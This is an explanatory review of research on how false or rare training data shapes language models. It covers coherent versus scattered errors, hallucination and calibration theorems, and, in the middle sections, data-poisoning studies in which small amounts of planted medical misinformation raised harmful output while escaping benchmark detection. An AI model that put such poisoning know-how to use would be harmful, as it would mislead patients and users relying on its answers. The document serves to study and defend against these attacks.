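A simple explanation is that scattered errors split the probability among many wrong answers. In the example with ten errors, the right solution has a probability of 0.50 and each wrong one has 0.05. A model that merely copied the corpus's probabilities and always gave the most probable answer would be right every time. With a single false rule, the right and wrong answers would each have a probability of 0.50. Models may therefore withstand scattered errors largely because the errors differ from each other, which requires no preference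 for truth. The model could still be underconfident, since it would assign only 50% to an answer that was always right, but Krestnikov did not measure calibration.

### When wrong solutions outnumber right ones

Krestnikov also trained the smallest model on versions of the second corpus in which the false rule was more common than the true one. When the two rules were equally common, the model assigned a higher probability to the false solution in 53% of pairs. This rose to 72% when 60% of the texts followed the false rule, to 85% when 70% did, and to 90% when 80% did. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution.

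A model that copied the frequencies perfectly would give the false solution a probability of 0.6 in the 60% case, and so would rate it higher in every pair. The small model followed the majority less consistently than that, so these figures don't mean that it exaggerated the majority view.

Right solutions got more than their proportional share even when random errors outnumbered them. In a test at 86 million parameters, each right solution appeared alongside one, two or four random errors. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was 57.3%, 40.9% and 31.4%, respectively, whereas copying the frequencies would have given 50%, 33.3% and 20%. Each measured share comes from only two training runs.

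### Evidence for compression as the cause

The experiment with several false rules is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it first seemed, because adding rules raised pair accuracy by splitting the errors' probability among more alternatives. When Krestnikov added a second false rule, pair accuracy in the smallest model rose from 47% to 78%, as predicted, but the correct share stayed at 48%. With ten rules, the correct share fell to 39%.

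Another test used false rules that took progressively more information to describe. Compression should make the longer rules easier to reject, but at 86 million parameters the correct share fell from 55.6% with the shortest rule to 51.3% with the longest. The 55.6% result is also an exception to the paper's main finding on coherent errors, because the shortest rule was a single consistent one and the models should not have rejected it at all.

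A later experiment better supports the idea that learnable errors survive training. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, Krestnikov compared random errors with errors that followed a hidden pattern. The pattern added one of ten fixed numbers to the product, depending on a digit in the problem. The correct share was about five points above 50% with random errors and about seven points below 50% with the learnable pattern. When the pattern was too hard to learn, the share was about 50%.

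Even then, the right answer remained more probable than the wrong answer that the pattern selected. A share below 50% can also mean that a model is worse at arithmetic, since a model that can't work out the answer will spread its probability over wrong ones. For these reasons, Krestnikov now describes compression as the motivation for the experiments rather than a mechanism they measured.

Other mechanisms could help models separate truth from falsehood. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed that a one-layer model can develop an internal distinction between true and false statements when true statements tend to appear near other true statements. Recognising one statement as true then helps the model predict the next. This explanation doesn't require the truth to be simpler than the alternatives. It suggests that errors could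 do less harm when concentrated in unreliable documents than when spread among accurate ones.

### Consequences for curation

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents that answer a question, and only 400 are right. If the other 600 are split evenly among 20 different mistakes, each mistake appears in only 30 documents, so the right answer would stay the most probable even if a filter missed most of the mistakes. If all 600 give the same false answer, a developer has to remove more than 200 of them, while keeping all 400 correct ones, before the right answer becomes the most probable.

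Consistent errors are also harder to find. A developer could detect scattered mistakes by comparing documents, because each mistake conflicts with what most other documents say. The same comparison would appear to confirm a false account that most documents share, such as the claim about fluoridated water and cancer in Dolma. A developer needs evidence from outside the corpus to find such an error. Deduplication helps only when the false account circulates as copies or near-copies.

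Adding text may help when removing text doesn't. Adding problems from related areas that used the true rules of differentiation raised the smallest model's pair accuracy on derivatives from 35% to 56% when these problems made up a quarter of the corpus. The gain was smaller when they made up half.

Krestnikov also added a check to each solution, such as substituting the answer back into the equation. A right solution leaves a remainder of zero, while a false one leaves a number that is hard to predict. In the smallest model, pair accuracy against coherent errors was 70.9% with these checks and 47.2% without them. At 86 million parameters, it was 60.5% with the checks and 51.4% without them. Krestnikov did not measure the correct share in this experiment, so the true preference may be smaller.

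Outside mathematics, a false account often conflicts with other facts in the corpus, and those facts could act as similar checks. A model would still have to connect them with the false account, and a false account with few testable consequences would be especially hard to reject.

### Natural text and larger models

Krestnikov repeated the comparison on Wikipedia paragraphs in which some names had been replaced. With consistent replacements, models of all four sizes chose the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they again showed no preference for the truth. With random replacements, they chose it in about 70% of pairs. This doesn't show a preference for the truth either, because there are so many possible wrong names that a model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score near 100%. The correct share was no more useful, because even models trained on unaltered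 Wikipedia scored below 6%, as thousands of possible wrong names together outweighed the right one.

In another test, the contradictory mathematics made up 8% of a corpus of educational web text. In the paper's early results, pair accuracy was 46.7% for coherent errors, close to chance, and 76.8% for random errors. The evidence from natural text therefore supports the claim that models don't reject coherent errors, but it provides little evidence about whether they reject random ones, because the random-error figure has the usual bias. Changing how the text was split into tokens also left pair accuracy for coherent errors near or slightly below 50%.

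Model size matters more when the test problems are absent from the training text. On these problems, only models with at least 418 million parameters clearly favoured right solutions over random errors, with correct shares of about 55% to 57%. Smaller models often couldn't work out the answers. For coherent errors, the correct share stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of 50% in every model up to 474 million parameters. The largest models in the study, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, were trained only on synthetic mathematics, so it is still unknown whether the contrast holds in a commercial model trained on ordinary text.

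### Random noise in web text

Some people take studies of models trained on text containing gibberish as evidence that models tolerate bad data. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) added sequences of random tokens to OpenWebText, a corpus of 8 billion tokens, and trained models with 124 million parameters on the result. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the corpus, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. Average accuracy on four text classification tasks was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

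Ru and colleagues also drew the random tokens from a narrow part of the vocabulary, which made the noise easier to learn. The resulting model predicted clean text better than the one trained on ordinary random noise, but its average classification accuracy was almost 1.5 points lower. A small effect on loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect on other tasks.

*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) tested models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and found that random noise can make training diverge, meaning that the loss rises out of control. Divergence was more common with more noise and in larger models, and adding layers increased the risk more than making the models wider. Mohri and colleagues, by contrast, found that large models tolerate gibberish.

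None of these studies tested false statements, and the theory that Ru and colleagues offer explains why their result may not apply to them. It assumes that clean text and noise never overlap. Let α be the proportion of noise, P_c the distribution of clean text and P_n the distribution of noise. After a passage x, the probability of the next token w in the mixed corpus is

P(w | x) = ((1 − α) P_c(x, w) + α P_n(x, w)) / ((1 − α) P_c(x) + α P_n(x))

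If x never occurs in the noise, both terms containing P_n are zero and the result is P_c(w | x). The words "The capital of Australia is" don't occur in random strings, so those strings don't change the best prediction for the next word.

A false statement can begin with the same words as a true one. If 20% of the sentences that begin this way continue with "Sydney", a model minimizes its loss by giving "Sydney" a probability of 20%. Training for longer would bring the model closer to that figure.

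## Small amounts of false text in training data

The Sydney example suggests that a false statement competes only with other text on the same subject. If so, even a tiny share of false text could matter when a corpus has little else on that subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text, and that standard medical tests did not reveal the change.

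### Harmful text from altered models

Alber and colleagues trained models from scratch on The Pile after replacing a small part of its text with false medical articles. They began with seven models of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on about 31 billion tokens. The control was trained on the unaltered corpus. For the other six, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens.

The articles covered general medicine, neurosurgery or medications. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics in each field. They targeted some and kept others as controls. The altered models wrote more harmful text about the targeted topics and about medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

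The researchers then used vaccine misinformation to look for the smallest share of false training text that had an effect. The lowest share was 0.001% of the training tokens, or about one million, in a model with 4 billion parameters trained on 105 billion tokens. To measure harm, they had the models continue short openings such as a vaccine's name followed by "safety" or "dangers". Clinical reviewers judged the continuations without knowing which model had written them.

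Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes a passage from the paper reporting that harmful content increased by 4.8% at this dose. The figure is almost certainly in percentage points, because the reviewers read hundreds of passages, and detecting a relative increase of 4.8% would take thousands unless most passages were harmful to begin with. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers at this dose contained incorrect information. That figure may be a total rather than an increase, or it may be for a different model.

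The evidence at the lowest dose is fairly weak. Carew, who summarised the study for physicians, gives a P value of 0.038, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researchers tested several doses, which made a significant result by chance more likely. Some of the openings also invited talk of harm, so the measured rates don't show how often a model would mislead someone who asked an ordinary question. The researchers also tested base models, without the post-training that a medical assistant would receive.

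An effect at 0.001% is less surprising given how little of the corpus covers any one topic. According to TechSpot, the 60 topics in the first experiments appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents, an average of 0.075% per topic if no document covered two. False text equal to 0.001% of the corpus would then be more than 1% of the text in documents that mention a typical topic. Many of those documents probably mention the topic only in passing, so the false text would be a larger share of the text about the topic itself.

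The experiment also bypassed curation by putting the false articles straight into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that researchers have to measure whether planted text survives curation rather than assume that it does.

### Medical exams and attempted repairs

The altered models scored about as well as the controls on five sets of medical questions. These included 1,273 questions from MedQA, based on licensing exams, and 4,183 from MedMCQA, based on entrance exams. Exams like these cover all of medicine, so few of their questions concern any one targeted topic.

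The models' small size may be another reason. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 31 billion tokens probably does little better than guessing on a licensing exam, so its accuracy can't fall much. A stronger model might show more of the damage.

Alber and colleagues also tried three common ways of improving a model's answers. They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied relevant PubMed abstracts in the prompt, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful text.

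However, the researchers tried the first two methods on the model with the 0.001% dose. The false articles had raised that model's rate of harmful text by only about five points, so even a method that removed the whole increase could easily have failed to show a statistically significant effect. The researchers also note that their models had no instruction training, which would have helped the models follow the added instruction or use the abstracts.

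### Medical text open to unverified content

Most of the medical text in The Pile comes from its two PubMed collections, one of full papers and one of abstracts, but Common Crawl also supplies a substantial share. Alber and colleagues divided The Pile's sources into "stable" ones, which had some form of human moderation when the corpus was built, and "vulnerable" ones, such as Common Crawl, the code-sharing site GitHub and YouTube subtitles, which did not. According to AMPLYFI's *Data Poisoning*, the vulnerable sources contain 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile.

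This percentage measures how much of the text lacked moderation, not how much of it is false. Many health pages in Common Crawl are accurate, while PubMed includes retracted papers and probably many from paper mills. Classifying the sources also took some judgment. The researchers counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors police one another, although anyone can edit it. They also counted old books as stable, even though their medical advice may be out of date.

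### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also proposed checking a model's answers. Their method uses a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug may treat which disease. The graph contains 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships extracted from PubMed. GPT-4 first breaks a passage into simple statements, and a smaller language model matches each one to the closest concepts and relationship in the graph. If the graph doesn't contain the matched relationship, the method flags the statement as potentially harmful. It reverses the result for negative statements, so "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph doesn't list aspirin as a treatment for it.

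Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports a test of a harmful-content check on 1,000 random passages. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (precision). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.7%.

These figures make the check look more useful than it is. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%, and this makes it possible to work out h, the share of test passages that were harmful. The left side below adds the harmful passages it missed to the harmless ones it flagged, and the right side is the total error rate:

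(1 − 0.919) × h + 0.919 × h × (1 − 0.803) / 0.803 = 1 − 0.781

This gives h ≈ 0.71, so the check wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. Flagging every passage would have given an F1 score of about 83%, only slightly lower than the check's actual score. In ordinary use, far fewer answers would be harmful. If one in ten were, about 85% of the check's warnings would be false alarms.

The likely reason is that no graph contains every true medical relationship, and the check can't tell a false statement from a true one that is missing from the graph. With a second graph, which contained only about 11% of the true relationships tested, the check caught even more of the harmful passages (94.5%), but it did so by flagging almost everything. The check could still help a human reviewer decide what to read first.

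### Unsupported claims in ordinary corpora

False medical claims also enter corpora without anyone planting them. For some, like the one about fluoridated water in Dolma, more documents support the claim than contradict it. By comparison, the false articles in the experiment by Alber and colleagues were a tiny minority.

*Diagnosing our datasets* found these claims but did not vary the corpus as Alber and colleagues did, so the two studies provide complementary evidence. Neither shows how many of a commercial model's medical errors come from false documents, since a model can also make mistakes on subjects that its training data barely covers.

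*Diagnosing our datasets* also found that some corpora contain little routine clinical language. It estimated how many documents use hospital shorthand in its medical sense. Dolma has about 204,000 such documents for "GBM", a brain cancer, but only 12 for "AVSS", meaning a patient has no fever and stable vital signs. "AVSS" appears 10,766 times in one collection of hospital discharge notes. Models interpreted shorthand better when it was more common in their corpora. When a corpus has only a dozen relevant documents, a few mistaken ones make up a large share of what a model can learn from, and a filter's errors also matter more.

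### From a false answer to a false decision

Researchers often test the effect of false training text by asking the model about the altered fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether the model's answer predicts what it does when a decision depends on that fact. They continued training eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text containing false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Matched controls received the same training with the true capitals. The main comparison used a large number of statements, 1,000 per country.

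For the direct test, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence about a country's capital and compared the probabilities of the true and false cities. The model failed if the false city was more probable.

The decision test was a guessing game with eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital was among four of the cities. A fixed rule then picked the card that best fitted the seven answers, so a different choice on the same board could only come from different answers.

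This table gives the results for five of the eight models, in percent. "False card" and "right card" are the shares of games that ended with each choice.

| Model | False answer to direct test | False card, true training | False card, false training | Right card, true training | Right card, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
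| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

All eight models gave the false answer on the direct test between 95.8% and 100% of the time, but their rate of choosing the false card was only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than that of the matched controls.

Part of the gap arises because the two tests aren't on the same scale. In the direct test, the false city wins if it is even slightly more probable than the true one. In the game, only four of the seven questions separate the two capitals, and the false card can beat the true one only if at least three of those four answers favour it, or if two do and it wins the tie-break.

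But the game's tolerance of errors doesn't explain the whole gap. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side in 42.4% of cases after false training, far below its 100% on the direct test. After true training, the figure was 27% to 29%. The direct test closely resembled the training statements, so it may largely have measured whether a model could complete a familiar sentence, which is easier than using the same fact to answer a different kind of question.

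### Effects that a factual test misses

The direct test can also miss damage. After training with 500 statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet its choice changed from the right card to the false one in 63 games, and 26 of those games involved these 15 cases. Two models trained on true statements would differ in this way in only about three games.

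In the cases that passed, the true capital was about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one before training on false text, but only 1.16 times as probable afterwards. Both results count as passes, so a developer who looked only at the answers would not see that the model's confidence in them had fallen sharply. Tian and Rizoiu did not measure calibration.

Some of the damage also was not obviously connected to the false fact. After false training, Gemma-2-9B chose the right card 26.4 points less often but the false card only 10.3 points more often. In the remaining new errors, it chose other cities. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the best overall match can be a third card.

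A broad exam was no better at detecting the change, which agrees with the finding of Alber and colleagues. On MMLU, a set of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 4.4 points lower after training on false capitals. The control trained on true capitals lost only 0.3 points less, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the loss therefore came from the additional training.

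### Arson claims about the Australian bushfires

Real misinformation often mixes accurate details with a misleading story, which makes it more complicated than an invented capital. Tian and Rizoiu therefore repeated the comparison with Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

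The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. The 100 passages totaled only about 4,500 tokens but made up 1.76% of the additional training text, 1,760 times the smallest share in the medical study. Each copy responded to 12 requests for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires. The researchers did three training runs with each kind of text, which gave 36 answers for each kind.

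After training on the false posts, 15 of the models' 36 answers contained the false claim that police had made arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Thirteen of the 15 false claims came in response to the 10 requests, out of 12, that did not mention arson. The three runs produced 5, 2 and 8 false claims in 12 answers each, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but neither control produced more than one in any run.

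Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others mentioned 133, 18 or 13 arrests. A test that searched for 183 would therefore have missed more than half of the false answers.

Another experiment separated the number from the wording. The researchers wrote passages that gave the number as either 24 or 183 and described either arrests for arson or charges over fires allegedly lit on purpose. There were 12 responses for each combination:

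| Training passages | Asserted arson arrests | Gave the number 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24, arrests | 7 of 12 | – |
| 183, arrests | 8 of 12 | – |
| 24, charges | 0 of 12 | – |
| 183, charges | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned a misleading account of the number from the wording, even when the passages gave the number correctly. A curation filter that checks only figures would pass such passages.

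Decisions based on the models' answers didn't become more accurate either when the models repeated the false number less often. The researchers asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The correct number, 24, is below both. As training continued, answers of 183, the false number, fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96 because the models gave other large numbers instead.

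The posts did not cause all of these errors. Models trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 results wrong, often because they guessed 133. After training on corrected posts, the models still got 48 of 96 wrong, and no model in any condition gave the correct number at the end of training.

### Correcting a model after false training

Further training may not repair a model that false statements have already affected, even if the new text leaves those statements out. Tian and Rizoiu found that after more training on text that did not mention the countries in those statements, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

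Training on the true statements restored correct direct answers but not always correct decisions. In one experiment, the earlier training data had contained false statements in place of the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but chose the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below chance. Controls that had never seen the false statements chose the right card in 88.4% of games after the same correction.

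The corrected models' yes-or-no answers had become almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. They had not gone back to the false capitals, which they chose on only 25 of 825 boards.

This failure may depend on how the false statements were combined with true ones. In a second experiment, the earlier training included both, and correction lowered the share of right choices only from 88.8% to 82.7%. That experiment is closer to an ordinary web corpus, which usually has accurate pages alongside the false ones. Both results come from a few runs of one model. Similar tests on Llama and Gemma were inconclusive because the correction also made their controls worse at the game.

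## Calibration and facts that appear only once

A model can produce false statements even if its training corpus contains none. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved this for a simplified setting in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which shows that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate close to the monofact rate, the share of fact occurrences in the corpus that belong to facts appearing exactly once. When many facts appear only once, many others are probably missing from the corpus altogether. A calibrated model assigns some probability to statements not found in the corpus, but the corpus gives it no basis for separating the missing facts from equally plausible falsehoods, so most of the new statements it generates are false.

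### The theorem

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't work out from the rest of its corpus. Systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, follow rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for it to get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala make these assumptions:

- Each document states at most one fact, and every statement in the corpus is true.
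- The documents are independent samples from a body of text that doesn't change.
- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the corpus, all statements absent from it are equally likely to be true.

Calibration here concerns the statements that a model generates without a prompt. A model is calibrated if the statements that it generates with any given probability have, on average, that same probability in ordinary text. For example, the statements that it generates with a probability of one in a million each must make up, on average, one millionth of ordinary text each. Miscalibration is the total probability that would have to move between statements to make the model calibrated, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

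For at least 99% of the corpora that could be sampled, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

where n is the number of documents. The third term is tiny when falsehoods are common enough, and the last is 0.7 percentage points for a million documents. No much higher bound is possible in general, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate.

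Most of the assumptions make hallucination less likely than it would be in practice, since real corpora contain errors. However, Kalai and Vempala accept that some features of real text, such as documents that contain several facts, might reduce the hallucination rate below the bound.

### A worked corpus

Suppose a corpus has ten documents, each giving one person's birthday. Ana's birthday appears in four documents, Ben's in two, and Carla's, David's, Elif's and Farid's in one each. Four of the ten documents contain a monofact, a fact that appears only once in the corpus, so the monofact rate is 40%.

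This figure is the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next document will state a fact missing from the corpus. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. In the example, a document about Ana or Ben states a fact that also appears in at least one of the other nine documents, while a document about any of the other four people does not. A document chosen at random therefore states a fact missing from the other nine in four cases out of ten, and an eleventh document should state a new fact about as often.

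Here are two models that could result from training on this corpus, with the probability each gives to a statement:

| Statement | Share of corpus | Copying model | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's birthday | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Ben's birthday | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| The other four birthdays | 10% each | 10% each | 10% each |
| All birthdays not in the corpus | 0% | 0% | 40% in total |

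The copying model never hallucinates, but it gives no probability to new birthdays, which should make up about 40% of future documents. Its miscalibration is therefore about 0.40, and the bound falls to zero.

The other model follows Kalai and Vempala's construction. It gives each of the six known birthdays a probability of 10%, even though Ana's is more common. It still counts as calibrated because the six should make up about 60% of future documents, or 10% each on average. It spreads the remaining 40% over every possible date for every person missing from the corpus. Only one date in 365 is right for each person, so about 39.9% of its output is false.

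Ten documents are far too few for the theorem to give a useful bound, because 7/√10 is greater than 1. A larger corpus tightens the bound but doesn't necessarily lower the monofact rate. In many natural distributions, a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however much data one collects.

References to published papers usually appear in several places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why models must invent them. They suggest that models' limited capacity may be the cause. Galactica invented references most often for papers that its corpus cited only once, but a limited capacity to memorise would also affect rarely cited papers most.

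### Questions and "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the corpus, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The correction terms in this version include

(35 + 6 ln N) / √N

where N is the number of training examples. This comes to about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 0.5 points for a billion, so the result is only useful for large training sets.

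The proof relates generating statements to classifying them as true or false. Any model can be used as a classifier by accepting the statements to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Let e be this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. The model then generates false statements at a rate of at least about 2e, minus its miscalibration and a small correction. For birthdays missing from the corpus, a classifier with no information might reject every date, which makes e one half. Nearly everything a well-calibrated model generates about those birthdays is then false.

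Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Let δ be the difference between how often the model gives an answer above the probability threshold and how often the corpus does. If the model gives such answers too often, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly below 1 would reduce the training loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier has magnitude δ, so δ is zero once training reaches a minimum. This argument covers calibration at only one threshold, which is a weaker requirement than a low expected calibration error (ECE).

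A model that answers from a fixed database and says "I don't know" to everything else can avoid hallucination, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it would not match the distribution of its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version published in *Nature*, also describe errors on one-off details as unavoidable during pretraining and say that later stages aim to correct them.

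### Calibrated statements and calibrated confidence

Calibration in the theorem compares how often a model generates a statement with how often the statement occurs in text, whereas ECE compares a model's confidence in its answers with how often they are right.

A model can hallucinate constantly and still have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Suppose someone asks it for an unknown person's birthday and it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Whichever date it picks, its confidence is 0.3% and it will be right about 0.3% of the time. But the user sees only the date, not the 0.3%. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

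The theorem does not establish that a corpus with many rare facts makes a model overconfident when answering questions. A low ECE on an exam also would not show that the model rarely hallucinates in free text. Kalai and Vempala say that their kind of calibration is often impossible to compute for a real model because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

A third kind of calibration compares how unpredictable a model's own text is with how well the model predicts human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measured this in four model families and found that the error shrinks more slowly as models grow if the text has a heavier tail of rare items. In theory, a tenfold increase in model size should reduce the error by about half on competition code but only by about a fifth on stories, and the measured trends were fairly close to this.

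### Tests with film records and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, were the first to test the relationship experimentally. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on IMDb film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated records according to a Pareto distribution, in which a few records are very common and most are rare, and changed its shape to set the monofact rate. Each model trained on 10,000 records and generated 10,000 more. They counted any generated record that was not in the full set of true records as a hallucination.

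The hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%. That is half the increase the theorem requires of a perfectly calibrated model. The results can still fit the theorem's bound because miscalibration rose with the monofact rate.

A bigram model hallucinates by joining part of one true record to part of another. When a few records fill most of the corpus, the model has fewer distinct records to combine. Some of the rise could therefore come from the number of distinct records rather than the share that appear once. Miao and Kearns also found that the effect's size varied a lot between kinds of model, so they treat the theorem as a guide to its direction.

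A further experiment changed calibration while keeping the monofact rate fixed. It gave some records extra weight in a trained model, as if those records had appeared once more. Upweighting 312 records, about 6% of the corpus, increased miscalibration and halved hallucination in some cases. The benefit was largest when the monofact rate was high. Adding a copy of every record had no effect, because the relative frequencies stayed the same.

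For the language-model tests, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of Google's T5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-2 on invented biographies with seven attributes, such as birth date, college and employer. The monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer monofacts hallucinated less and learned the facts sooner.

The best-known result comes from the smallest T5 model, trained at a monofact rate of 27.65%. For the last third of training, the researchers repeated 5% of the biographies ten times. The model's hallucination fell by about 40%, its miscalibration rose, and its accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same. A model trained without the repetition slowly became more accurate but kept hallucinating more.

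The best timing for repetition depended on the type of model. In GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of most current language models, repetition at the start of training reduced hallucination by 8% to 10%, while repetition at the end increased it. In T5, early repetition made no difference. Combining early and late repetition did not help either type of model. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to what repetition would do in a current chatbot.

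Hallucination may also have fallen in T5 simply because the model generated the repeated biographies more often. Once 5% of the biographies appear ten times each, they make up about a third of the training examples. If the model then generates them about a third of the time, and gets them right, hallucination would fall by roughly a third even if the model learned nothing more about anyone else. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that a model may become inclined to produce the repeated facts. They offer a similar explanation, that repetition moves probability from uncertain statements to ones the model has learned well.

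### Source restriction, deduplication and repetition

Limiting a corpus to reliable sources can remove false statements but leave rare facts rare, or even make common facts rare. Suppose 100 facts each appear in one journal article and two blog posts, and the blogs also contain 20 false claims. A corpus limited to journals excludes the false claims, but each fact now appears only once, so the monofact rate among true statements rises from 0% to 100%. Real corpora are less extreme, but a result that only one paper reports is still a monofact, however reliable the paper.

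Restricting the corpus can also reduce the monofact rate. Personal posts contain many details that nobody else records, and a model trained on few such posts will seldom generate statements about such details. Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to each type of fact separately, so a developer would have to count monofacts among the facts that users will ask about.

Deduplication could raise the monofact rate by removing copies of a page that was the only source of a fact. Miao and Kearns argue that this is a reason not to deduplicate everything. However, the theorem assumes independently sampled documents, and a deduplicated corpus isn't an independent sample, so its monofact rate doesn't directly predict the hallucination rate. Duplicates also encourage memorisation, and Miao and Kearns warn that too many could harm tasks such as arithmetic, where a model has to learn a rule.

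Some developers already repeat selected text for other reasons, as the Olmo 3 developers did with their highest-scoring web documents. This repetition may reduce false statements about what those documents cover while making calibration somewhat worse, but it adds no information about facts that appear once elsewhere. Miao and Kearns chose the examples to repeat at random. They suspect that repeating facts that appear only once would work better, but have not tested this.

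### What a model loses without monofacts

Reducing the number of monofacts has another cost. A new scientific idea is also a statement missing from the corpus, so a model that only repeats what it has seen can't propose one. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, dropped the assumption that all missing statements are equally likely to be true. If a proportion γ of a model's plausible new candidates are true, it should produce

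γ / (1 − γ)

discoveries for every hallucination among them. With γ = 0.2, that is one discovery for every four hallucinations.

In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B to propose chemical formulas with requested properties. They defined a monofact as a combination of elements that appeared in only one training example, and varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100%. They tested the models on materials added to a public database after the snapshot used for training. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the recorded formula for 21.3% of these materials at a monofact rate of 0% and for 27.8% at 100%. On unseen materials from the training snapshot, correct and false new formulas both became more common as the rate rose.

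To address the weakness in the bigram experiment, the researchers ran a separate test in which they fixed the number of distinct element combinations and varied only how many appeared once. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate.

This study also measured ECE, using how often a formula appeared among the 16 attempts as the model's confidence in it. ECE barely changed with the monofact rate after one pass through the training data. After three or five passes, it rose with the monofact rate, and additional monofacts no longer led to more discoveries. Repeating an entire dataset thus harmed calibration in a neural network, which keeps memorising with each pass. Adding a copy of every record had no effect on the bigram models because they depend only on relative frequencies.

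### Post-training and test scoring

Post-training usually reduces calibration, and it did so for GPT-4. According to OpenAI results that Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards. Reducing hallucinations requires some loss of calibration in the theorem's sense, because a model that says "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its corpus no longer matches the corpus. But this loss need not make the model's confidence less reliable, since a model that abstains when unsure could have an ECE of zero on the questions it answers.

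Label smoothing can limit the damage to calibration from training on example answers. It trains the model to give the right token most of the probability instead of all of it. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), label smoothing reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

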